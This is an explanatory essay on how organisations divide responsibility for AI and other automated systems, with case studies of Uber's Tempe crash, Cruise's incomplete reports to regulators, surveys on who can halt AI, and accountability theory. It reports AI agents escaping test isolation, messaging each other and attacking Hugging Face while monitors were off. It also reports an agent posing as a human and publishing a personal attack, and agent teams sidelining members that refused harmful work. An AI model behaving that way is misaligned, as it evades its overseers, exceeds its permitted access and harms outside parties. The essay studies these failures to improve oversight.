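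Each tool goes through several stages, and its team needs the committee's approval to move to the next one. After developing the tool, the team runs it silently, making predictions about current patients that clinicians don't see. The tool then has a limited trial in real care before it enters general use, when the committee continues to monitor it. By 2022 the committee was managing 52 models, according to an account its staff published that year.

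The silent stage gathers evidence without putting patients at risk, but it delays any benefit and cannot show how people will react to the tool. Suppose a tool for detecting a dangerous infection raises 100 alerts a day and only five of those patients have the infection. The predictions might look useful on paper, but busy nurses could soon start ignoring the alerts. The limited trial is meant to find such problems, which neither the supplier nor a statistician could find from old records.

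### Uber's fatal crash

Uber and the robotaxi company Cruise developed their own driving software, so each was both a developer and a deployer. Deployers can still learn from their accidents, because investigators published much more detail about how each company divided its work than banks and hospitals usually publish about themselves.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions,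 so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though it trained its human operators for this.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the car travelled about 19 metres and the operator got no warning.

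Uber had also limited automatic braking to about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If braking at that limit could not prevent a crash, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Volvo's emergency braking might have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies expected the two sets of radars to interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the crash in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British research group, reached a similar conclusion on a test track.

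These choices left the operator as the main defence, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Until autumn 2017 Uber had put two people in each car, with a different job for each. It gave both jobs to one person after a new tablet made the second person's job simpler, which allowed it to run more test cars. Managers could check on operators through cameras in the cars, but they rarely did so unless someone had reported a problem.

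Uber had a reason for each of these decisions, but nobody's main job was to consider them together. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked solely on the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was also supposed to act as safety manager. A dedicated safety manager could well have asked what would happen if an operator looked away, though they might not have found the faults in the software.

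Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, it had removed the one-second delay and allowed the software to brake hard to soften a crash. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The two systems had apparently been incompatible only because nobody had integrated them, which engineers did by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and working out which braking command should take priority.

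Uber put a second person back in each car and created a safety department, led by a new hire with long experience in the field. It moved operational safety and training from the operations department to the safety department, and made them independent of the teams that developed and tested the software. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop.

It is hard to say how much the reorganisation improved safety. The technical changes would probably have mattered more in Tempe than the reorganisation. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact. The safety department also had an easier job than its predecessors would have had, because in 2019 Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Uber expected its full system for managing safety to take four or five years to build, but sold the division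 to a competitor, Aurora, before then.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had the specialist teams that Uber had lacked, including ones for safety, legal affairs and government relations. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

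Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. The lawyers interviewed 88 people, none of them regulators, and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. The report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, gives an almost hourly account of events.

At 3:45 the next morning Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an online chat that the car had moved after hitting the woman. Staff discussed this at a 6:00 crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. Later that day Cruise briefed the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had licensed its driverless cars. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and wait for questions.

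Before the federal meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel said that the car's movement was probably the biggest issue, and Wood prepared a technical explanation in case anyone asked. But Wood's internet connection kept failing during the meeting, so the regulators did not see the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Much the same happened with the Department of Motor Vehicles. The department maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, but most of the Cruise staff present remembered showing the full version. City transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruption that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

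Some of this happened because departments did not pass on information. Cruise's chief legal officer and its vice president of global government affairs both went into briefings without knowing about the dragging, hours after their colleagues had discussed it. But Wood, who had first reported the dragging, attended all four briefings and played the video. The staff who dealt with regulators had the right expert with them, but had not made anyone responsible for telling the regulators what Wood knew.

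Cruise's lawyers relied largely on a paralegal to handle the written reports to the federal regulator, and the paralegal didn't know at first that the car had dragged the victim. The first report needed approval from the deputy general counsel and the communications director. It left out the dragging, although the rules required details of what happened after a crash. A week later, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the accident or the victim. One replied that there was none, referring only to the victim's condition, and the paralegal filed a second report with no changes and no legal review. Cruise described the dragging only in its third report, after GM had pressed for it.

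Meanwhile, senior leaders were preoccupied with press stories that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. They decided not to correct Cruise's earlier public statement, and communications staff continued to tell reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Around midday, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the evidence did not justify doing so.

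Vogt and West could point out that this was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. That record showed how rarely the cars hit people, but the safety staff were worried about what a car might do after hitting someone, and Cruise had almost no reassuring evidence about that.

On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. A short voluntary pause and a frank explanation on 3 October would almost certainly have harmed the company less.

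The Cruise report blamed poor leadership and the lack of anyone in overall charge, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise accepted these conclusions and disclosed that the Justice Department was also investigating. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Given that admission, the law firm's conclusion about intent seems too lenient. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

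The lawyers' most practical recommendation was that a senior engineer or chief safety officer should approve every accident report together with a lawyer who knows the regulations. Under this rule, someone who understood the car's movements and someone who understood the reporting rules would both have had to read Cruise's report before the company sent it in October 2023.

### Who can stop an AI system in an ordinary company

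Vogt and West could have taken Cruise's cars off the road that afternoon. But many companies use dozens of AI tools in different departments, some hidden inside other software, so it may be unclear who could stop a particular tool.

*The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) presents a survey by Schellman, a firm that audits companies' AI governance. The respondents were 525 people in the United States who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI, according to *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026). ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 professionals around the world in 2026. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 technology executives early that year, according to CIO Dive. Sedgwick, which manages risks and insurance claims, surveyed 300 senior leaders at Fortune 500 companies (Fortune, 2025). Most of these sponsors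 sell services or training that a worrying result would help to promote.

| Survey | Who is responsible | How much control they have |
|---|---|---|
| Schellman | 42% leave decisions on buying and adopting AI to the chief information officer (CIO) or head of IT | 54% regularly report on AI governance to the board or an equivalent body |
| ISACA | 28% say the board or executives are ultimately responsible, and 20% don't know who is | 56% don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident |
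| IBM, from CIO Dive | Two-thirds of CIOs and chief technology officers say they are accountable for AI systems they don't fully control | 70% say teams deploy AI faster than IT can track |
| Sedgwick, from Fortune | 70% have an AI risk committee and 41% a dedicated governance team | 14% say they are fully ready to deploy AI |

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite Schellman's 42% figure, which is about buying and adopting AI, and add that the same person often lacks the authority to halt a deployment. Schellman's article does not support this addition. Its complaint is almost the opposite, that one executive can approve a tool and judge its risks with nobody in a position to object. Another Schellman summary reports that 37% hold the CIO ultimately accountable when something goes wrong, so in many companies the person who chose the tool may also have to admit that it was a bad choice.

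A senior title doesn't guarantee authority. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth*, a summary of the research firm's 2026 survey, reports that about 48% of respondents have a chief AI officer, but only 4% name that officer as the final decision-maker on major AI investments. Some of these officers may still be able to block a dangerous use, which is a separate power from approving investments.

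ISACA's poll comes closest to showing whether companies can halt an AI system. Its results are less alarming than they first appear, because about four in five of the respondents who gave an estimate thought they could do it within an hour, and a privacy specialist who didn't know may have a colleague who does. But the poll covered only how quickly a company could stop a system, not who could give the order. In an emergency, a system that takes an hour to stop could keep running for much longer while managers argue about who should decide.

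Stopping a supplier's AI can be even harder. If a hiring system ranks applicants with built-in AI, the employer may have to switch off the whole system to stop the ranking. Schellman found that only 36% of boards regularly discuss the risks of third-party AI. A manager with full authority may hesitate if stopping the AI also stops the work, so the company needs another way to do the job. A comment ISACA published on its poll recommends fallback options and tested procedures as well as clear authority. A company could test all of these by asking its staff to switch off one system and carry on without it.

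## When divided units act inconsistently

When units are divided, a company can know exactly who may switch off an AI system and still leave it running because nobody with that power realises anything is wrong. A risk may also fall between two units' responsibilities, or two units may apply different standards to the same system. Sometimes every unit improves its own results while the company as a whole does worse.

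### A risk that no unit covers

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills reached systems outside the company, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not using them on these tests. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had focused this monitoring on the work it judged riskiest, where advanced models might have access to sensitive systems, and had left out some other runs that used tools.

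The tests also lacked the protections in OpenAI's public products, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. The company found that its newer monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

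Each omission was defensible by itself. Testing a model with every safeguard on could understate what a thief might do with it, and monitoring uses expensive computing power. But together, the omissions meant that some of OpenAI's least restrained models were also among those it monitored least. OpenAI describes gaps in coverage but gives little detail about which team was responsible for what, so attributing the problem to the division of work is partly a guess. Still, someone responsible for the safety of the tests as a whole would have had good reason to ask what would happen if the models' isolation failed.

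If a developer protects only its riskiest work, most of the remaining risk can come from the work it left unprotected. Suppose it runs 1,000 jobs. The riskiest 200 each have a 1% chance of causing a serious incident and the other 800 each have a 0.2% chance, so it should expect 3.6 incidents. If it monitors the riskiest 200 and prevents 90% of their incidents, it should still expect 1.8, almost nine-tenths of them from the 800 unmonitored jobs.

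OpenAI later built a central system for stopping research jobs, which also keeps track of them all. This makes a job harder to overlook, but somebody still has to decide how closely to watch each one.

### Two standards for one model

OpenAI has two overlapping safety frameworks. It wrote the Preparedness Framework for its own purposes and the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, and the two define the worst harms very differently.

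| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Manipulating people | Outside the framework | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| Who looks after it | Safety Advisory Group | Legal staff, who oversee updates with other teams |

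Suppose a model could help cause an accident that kills 200 people. That would count as severe harm under the legal framework but fall well short of the definition in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A lawyer and a safety tester could therefore disagree about whether the model poses a severe risk, even if they agree about what it can do.

Although the two frameworks' definitions differ, the legal framework's upper two tiers for biology and cybersecurity repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. This makes contradictory test results less likely. However, OpenAI designed those thresholds with thousands of deaths in mind, so a model below them might still be able to contribute to an accident that kills 60 people. Testers might regard such a model as safely below the threshold when the legal definition requires them to look further.

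The frameworks also differ less on manipulation than they first appear to. The legal framework covers election interference and other organised campaigns to distort public opinion, but OpenAI thinks it can often address these better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. The risk of manipulation therefore seems unlikely to delay a launch under either framework.

OpenAI says it keeps both frameworks because they serve different purposes. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including its practices that go beyond the law. The legal framework applies the relevant parts to particular regulations. Keeping them separate also lets OpenAI change its own definitions as the science develops, and cover models below the computing-power thresholds set in law.

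This explanation is reasonable because, if OpenAI merged the frameworks, it might have to take every change to its internal rules through a legal process, or write those rules so cautiously that they no longer went beyond the law. The drawback of keeping both is that staff have to know which definition applies to which decision. OpenAI could reduce the confusion by publishing a comparison of the two and telling staff to follow the stricter one whenever they conflict. The Safety Advisory Group already advises under both frameworks, so it could probably spot many of the conflicts.

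### Safety and ethics specialists

People from different professions may also judge a model by different standards. AI safety researchers mostly study how to control capable models and prevent catastrophes, while AI ethics researchers focus on bias, injustice and other harms that AI already causes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the main complaints on each side. Some ethicists argue that worrying about speculative disasters diverts money and attention from people AI is harming now. Some engineers find calls for justice or inclusion too vague to turn into changes to a model.

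Suppose a developer adds a filter to stop its chatbot from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The filter blocks nearly every dangerous question, so the safety testers approve it. But it also blocks 1% of harmless biology questions in English and 6% of those in Swahili, a gap that a fairness specialist would want to fix before launch. If the testers and the specialist never compare results, the developer may release the filter without knowing about the gap.

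Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration between safety and ethics researchers in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps through a chain of co-authors, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels made no difference.

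They also conclude that the links between the fields depend on a few people, since 58% of the shortest paths between the two ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration probably reflects how scientists collaborate in general. The boundary between the fields is also blurred, as just over half of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both.

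In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They used an AI model to score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

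The 95.4% figure makes the divide look more hostile than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot distinguish a paper that refuses to engage from one that is about something else. An engineer who writes about protecting image-recognition software from tampering may have no quarrel with ethicists. The scoring also involved much judgement. The researchers' scores initially agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores.

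Their most useful finding for a company may be which subjects the two fields share. Papers that seriously combined the fields often discussed whose values a model should follow. None of the 59 papers in this group dealt with how well models withstand attacks, a subject that appeared in a fifth of the disengaged papers. Judging the unfair weapons filter requires knowledge of both attacks and fairness, so it falls into this gap.

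It is unclear how far the divide extends into companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left fieldwork on institutions to others, and Roytburg and Miller excluded companies' technical reports. Two employees may also work together every day without writing a paper together. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) come closer to everyday work in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of people in industry. They found that practitioners had limited training, uneven support from their organisations and few methods suited to their daily work. These obstacles could make it harder to combine safety and ethics, but they don't show that specialists in the two fields avoid each other.

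Colleagues also share managers, models and launch dates, so they have more reason to talk than academics who attend different conferences. Google's responsibility team, for example, studied both weapons risks and chatbots' effects on users. Companies recruit from both research communities, so new employees probably bring different habits, but that doesn't mean 95% of a company's safety staff ignore its ethicists.

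### Better numbers, worse results

Two units can share a standard and still harm each other's work if their managers judge them by different numbers. Suppose a developer judges its safety unit by the share of dangerous requests that get past its filter, and its product team by the share of harmless requests the chatbot refuses. The filter misses 2% of the 1,000 dangerous requests users send each day, so 20 get through, and the chatbot refuses 3% of harmless requests.

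The safety unit makes the filter stricter, which cuts the share of dangerous requests it misses from 2% to 1% but raises wrongful refusals to 3.5%. The product team responds by removing the filter for trusted business customers, who send 20% of the harmless requests and only 5% of the dangerous ones.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety unit: dangerous requests the filter misses | 2% | 1% |
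| Product team: harmless requests refused | 3% | 2.8% |
| Whole company: dangerous requests answered each day | 20 | About 60 |

Both units can report an improvement, although the chatbot now answers three times as many dangerous requests. The filter catches all but about 10 of the 950 requests it checks, but another 50 from business customers bypass it. The safety unit would miss those 50 if it measured only the filter's performance.

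Uber's test cars had a similar problem before the fatal crash in Tempe. Delaying automatic braking made driving smoother, and putting one operator in each car instead of two allowed more testing. Together, these changes left a single distracted person as the main defence against a crash.

### Warnings that stay in one team

OpenAI's staff had several chances to realise what its models were doing before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May 2026, one team saw a model leaving messages for other models and noticed that some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the models' messages and decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

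OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the models' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and testing resumed. But the people leading the response did not know that the models had been exchanging messages, or why it mattered, even though other staff had seen them do it weeks earlier.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI took another three days to find evidence that its own models were responsible.

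Each warning may have looked minor to the people who received it. Suppose that 1% of tests have a serious problem, and a certain kind of warning is five times as likely in those tests as in the others. After one warning, the chance of a serious problem is only about 5%, so a team might reasonably carry on. After three independent warnings, it is about 56%. If three teams see one warning each, all of them may let the test continue, whereas one person who saw all three warnings would probably stop it.

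This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because OpenAI's staff presumably saw many other odd events that summer that came to nothing. A rule requiring them to report every such event to every team would soon have produced more reports than people could handle. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. The rule on restarting could be especially valuable, because testing resumed in July before the people in charge understood what had happened. OpenAI could require whoever approves a restart to first ask other teams whether they have seen anything similar.

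### Remedies and their costs

Companies can coordinate their units in several ways, but each has a cost.

| Remedy | What it could prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One owner for each system | Risks that fall between units | Decisions queue up for the owner, and other people may look less hard for problems |
| Shared measures | Units improving their own numbers at each other's expense | No unit fully controls the result |
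| Staff rotation | Conflicting standards and warnings that stay in one team | People spend time learning new jobs and lose some expertise |
| Joint incident reviews | Repeated failures to pass on information | They take up staff time, often after the harm has happened |
| One written safety argument | Gaps in coverage and conflicting standards | It takes time to write and soon becomes out of date |

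The most direct evidence supports naming an owner and writing down what safety requires, although it comes from teams of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared software built by a single agent with software built by a team that included a manager and eight coders. The software had to balance safety against business results. Teams could act less safely than a single agent, largely because their members checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

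One remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change anyone's files. This helped, and so did a document from the team's coordinator setting out what safety required. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. This suggests that a company should give someone the power to fix problems, because more discussion alone may achieve little.

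The researchers could give teams the same task and change only how they were organised, which most research on companies can't do. But an AI coder has no career to protect and won't resent a colleague who rewrites its work. A human safety lead with the same formal permission may find that nobody will cooperate. The lawyers who investigated Cruise blamed its failures partly on having nobody in overall charge, which is at least consistent with the experiment.

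There is less direct evidence for shared measures. Sengul's evidence for pursuing two goals together is encouraging, but it comes from French factories. In the filter example, the developer could judge both units by how many dangerous requests the chatbot answers across all its versions and how many harmless ones it refuses. Both units would then see the number of dangerous requests answered rise from 20 to 60. But each might wait for the other to fix the problem, since neither would get all the credit or blame.

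Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model can pass only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. Such a test could catch a filter that blocks too many questions in Swahili. But a single pass-or-fail result could hide why a model failed. Reporting the two results separately, while requiring a model to pass both, would be better.

The evidence for staff rotation is mostly indirect. Lawrence and Lorsch found that the people who coordinated departments well usually understood both sides, but they did not test whether moving staff around gives people that understanding. Rotation can also use up a lot of working time. A biologist who joins the product team for six months and needs two months to learn the job spends a third of the posting learning it. Rotating a few people whose work regularly involves both departments may be enough.

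OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that an incident review can find information that never reached the right people. It linked the warning signs that one team saw in May to the leaders who missed their significance in July. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review could explain much about the models' behaviour that week, but it did not cover how staff had handled the earlier warnings.

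Finding a failure does not always prevent it from happening again. Another OpenAI agent reached the internet in September, a few weeks after the company published its investigation. OpenAI responded within hours, whereas in July it took about a week to learn of the Hugging Face attack. Better monitoring may have contributed as much to the faster response as the review did. Companies could get more from joint reviews if they also held them after small incidents. If the team that saw the signs in May had joined a review of the outage in early July, OpenAI might have understood the danger before it resumed testing.

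A single written safety argument would help most with risks that fall between units' responsibilities. To argue that a whole system is safe, the writers would have to list every way the company trains, tests and uses the model and explain what prevents harm in each. For the July tests, they would have had to write that the safeguards were reduced, the monitors were off and safety depended entirely on keeping the models isolated, and someone would probably have objected.

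The document in *Aligning AI Teams* was much simpler than a full safety argument, so it is only weak evidence for one. OpenAI moved some way towards a single account in November 2026 by describing its safeguards from research to release in one place. A developer that changes its models every few weeks may struggle to keep a long document accurate, and relying on an outdated one could leave staff worse off than knowing they have none.

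Too much coordination can also remove a useful check. Two independent reviewers catch more unsafe models than two who copy each other, so a company that makes every unit accept one safety argument may repeat any mistake in that argument in every unit. It would be safer to give all the units the same facts and let them reach their own conclusions. For example, a fairness specialist and a weapons tester should both see the filter's full results, but neither should have to approve it because the other has.

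## Who answers when many units share a decision

A company that lets several units judge the same system may catch more faults, but it can be hard to say who should answer for the ones it misses. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the result.

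### The problem of many hands

Suppose a chatbot harms several people by giving them dangerous medical advice. An engineer had left some unreliable health forums in the training data. A tester had checked the model's medical answers, but only in short conversations. A product manager had removed a warning that annoyed users, and an executive had approved the launch after reading a one-page summary. Each choice was defensible by itself, and the harm would not have happened without all four. It would be unfair to hold the tester responsible for everything, but if the company excuses all four people, nobody answers for the harm.

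Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, because neither accounts for what each person did. Thompson accepts that fining an organisation can be appropriate. But if only the organisation is responsible, its careful and careless employees are equally guilty or equally innocent.

Thompson holds individuals responsible if they helped to cause the harm, by acting or failing to act, and did not do so through ignorance or compulsion. This test could excuse nearly everyone in a large company, depending on which excuses are accepted. Suppose three reviewers vote on a release, a majority decides, and all three vote yes. Each can truthfully say that the model would have passed anyway. Accepting that excuse would clear all three, so Thompson would still count each vote as a cause. Each would have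 been necessary if one of the other reviewers had voted no. Ignorance is no excuse for an executive who should have expected the kind of mistake that happened. An executive who rewards staff for finishing quickly should expect a few of them to skip checks, even without knowing which checks.

Even so, the harm may be far greater than these four people can fairly answer for. Thompson therefore suggests looking ahead, by making named overseers responsible for the organisation's design. They would watch how it divides its work and change any arrangement likely to cause harm. In the chatbot example, they should have noticed that the tester never saw the product manager's changes. If they miss such a flaw, it is clear whom to blame, even though many people caused the harm. The overseers need to be independent and well informed. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because people usually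 get inside knowledge by staying close to the colleagues they oversee.

An investigation also has to discuss individuals, because it must separate their errors from faults in the design. Thompson criticises the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately declining to do so. OpenAI's vagueness about which teams were responsible for the Hugging Face attack is a similar weakness. However, staff who expect punishment may hide what they know, which is why many engineering companies hold reviews that blame nobody. A company can get some accountability and some openness if it promises not to punish honest mistakes but still names the person who has to fix the problem.

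### Decoupling, and blame without power

The problem of many hands is easy to confuse with two others. One is decoupling, where the person responsible may be obvious, such as an executive who launches a chatbot without waiting for the medical test that company policy requires. The other arises when a company blames a unit that could not have prevented the harm. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *nominal responsibility* for cases in which someone has a formal duty but no authority to intervene. For example, a head of safety might ask for another week of tests, get a refusal from the chief executive, and then lose the job when the model fails.

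The three problems need different remedies. Clearer duties help with the problem of many hands, but they could make nominal responsibility worse if the head of safety gets more duties but no more power. Decoupling mainly needs enforcement, because the company already has a rule that somebody is ignoring.

Nguyen and colleagues drew on 15 papers and on interviews with 27 AI professionals. They found 48 passages about responsibility being spread too thinly inside an organisation, but only six about nominal responsibility. The researchers note that these counts don't show how common each problem is.

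They also make a bolder claim, that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try. Their main example is an AI agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw. When a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular programming library, rejected the agent's code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer. It had been posing as a human programmer, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. About a quarter of the comments the volunteer saw took the agent's side.

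An AI agent can't pay a fine or fear losing its job, so someone else has to answer for it. A rule that every agent's account must name its operator would have given the volunteer somebody to complain to, so the case does not show that accountability was permanently impossible. Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing an arrangement can make accountability possible, so their claim is that effort fails while the arrangement stays the same. This is a useful warning against asking staff to try harder when nobody has the power to act.

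### What staff told interviewers

Interviews provide some of the best evidence of how these problems arise at work. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues spoke in late 2019 to 26 people at 19 organisations whose work included making AI fairer or more accountable. Fourteen of them worked on this alone, and eleven did it as volunteers outside their official jobs. When one interviewee raised the subject, colleagues wondered, "Whose job is this?"

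Much of the work was not part of anyone's job, so it depended on whoever cared enough to do it. Managers mostly acted because of bad publicity or fear of it, and some employees got attention by asking what would happen if journalists found out. At a workshop on the early results, Rakova and colleagues gathered suggestions for improvement, including veto power for staff at several levels. A veto would give isolated employees some authority, but neither the interviews nor the workshop tested whether it works.

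By 2022 more companies had specialists in AI ethics, but many of them still had little power. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly to ethics staff, but conflicts arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because the people who controlled the budget and schedule were accountable for the launch. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it obstructed a product.

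Ethics staff also struggled to make a financial case for changes. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that slowing the product down would lose less money than leaving it alone, but never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke up working relationships, and the same intern had three bosses in three months. A director at another large company said there had been no need to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms.

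Ali and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In the first, staff ignore the company's policy, as when a team skips its fairness review. In the second, staff follow the policy but it has little effect on the result, as when a team holds the review two days before launch, too late to change the model. The second kind is harder for an outsider to detect because the review is on record.

These interviews probably give a fair picture of the obstacles, but not of how common they are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. The people with the worst experiences may have kept quiet, or they may have been the most willing to talk.

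Later research suggests some improvement. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that early papers often described companies that had principles but did not put them into practice. Recent papers more often describe compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees. But more than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and staff in several studies worry that reviews are becoming box-ticking. One reasonable interpretation is that the first kind of decoupling is becoming less common and the second kind more common.

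People also remain uncertain about who is responsible, despite the new policies. Some of the professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) were certain that the company providing an AI system is responsible for it, wherever its data and components came from. Others thought that responsibility had become unclear because so many organisations contribute to a system.

Most of the studies in the review by Deng and colleagues used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they show what staff experience much better than what causes it. They also cover responsible AI in general, including fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions. A team that tests models for biological weapons risks at a leading developer may have more influence than a fairness specialist at a shopping website, or it may face more pressure because the launches are worth more.

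### "Ethics suppression" at four companies

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) blames competition for much of this weakness. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and defines ethics suppression as a situation in which ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. This can happen without anyone rejecting ethics. When a rival launches a product, managers may shorten reviews, treat objections as advice, or divide oversight among so many departments that none can insist on a change.

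At Google, responsibility for ethics was spread across engineering, policy, legal, product and research teams. Frimpong argues that this made ethics more visible but weakened the authority of the people working on it. Ethics suppression differs from *ethics washing*, in which a company uses ethical language mainly to improve its public image. It is closer to decoupling, but the term is useful for describing how a review can lose influence over time even when the policy stays the same.

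The evidence does not establish that competition is the cause. Frimpong worked alone, using public documents rather than interviews or internal records, and acknowledges that such sources can't reveal how companies made their decisions. A more basic problem is that the study included only companies that faced strong competition and already had a documented governance dispute. It had no companies in less competitive markets or without such disputes for comparison, so it was almost certain to find competition and governance disputes together.

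Microsoft should have been the hardest case for the theory, because Frimpong found less visible conflict there. Yet Frimpong counts it as further support, arguing that even a company with well-developed rules remains exposed to pressure. If both conflict and its absence support the theory, it is hard to see what could count against it. The timing also fits the theory poorly, since the best-known dispute at Google led to the departures of the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the present race.

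A better test would follow one company over time. If its managers accepted 60% of safety objections in the months before a rival's launch and 30% of similarly serious objections in the months after, competition would be a plausible explanation. Only the companies have the records needed for this test.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can rarely reorganise a real company as an experiment, but they can easily reorganise a team of AI agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve tasks to single agents and to teams. Ten tasks involved advising businesses in situations based on conduct that American regulators had penalised, and two involved writing software. On average, the teams served the business goals better than the single agents but behaved less ethically.

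In the advisory tasks, when some agents refused to help with a harmful proposal, the other agents stopped emailing them and finished it without them. For Claude Opus 4.1, the main model in the study, refusals explained only about a fifth of the ethical gap between single agents and teams. Most of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues compared only the proposals that did what the client wanted.

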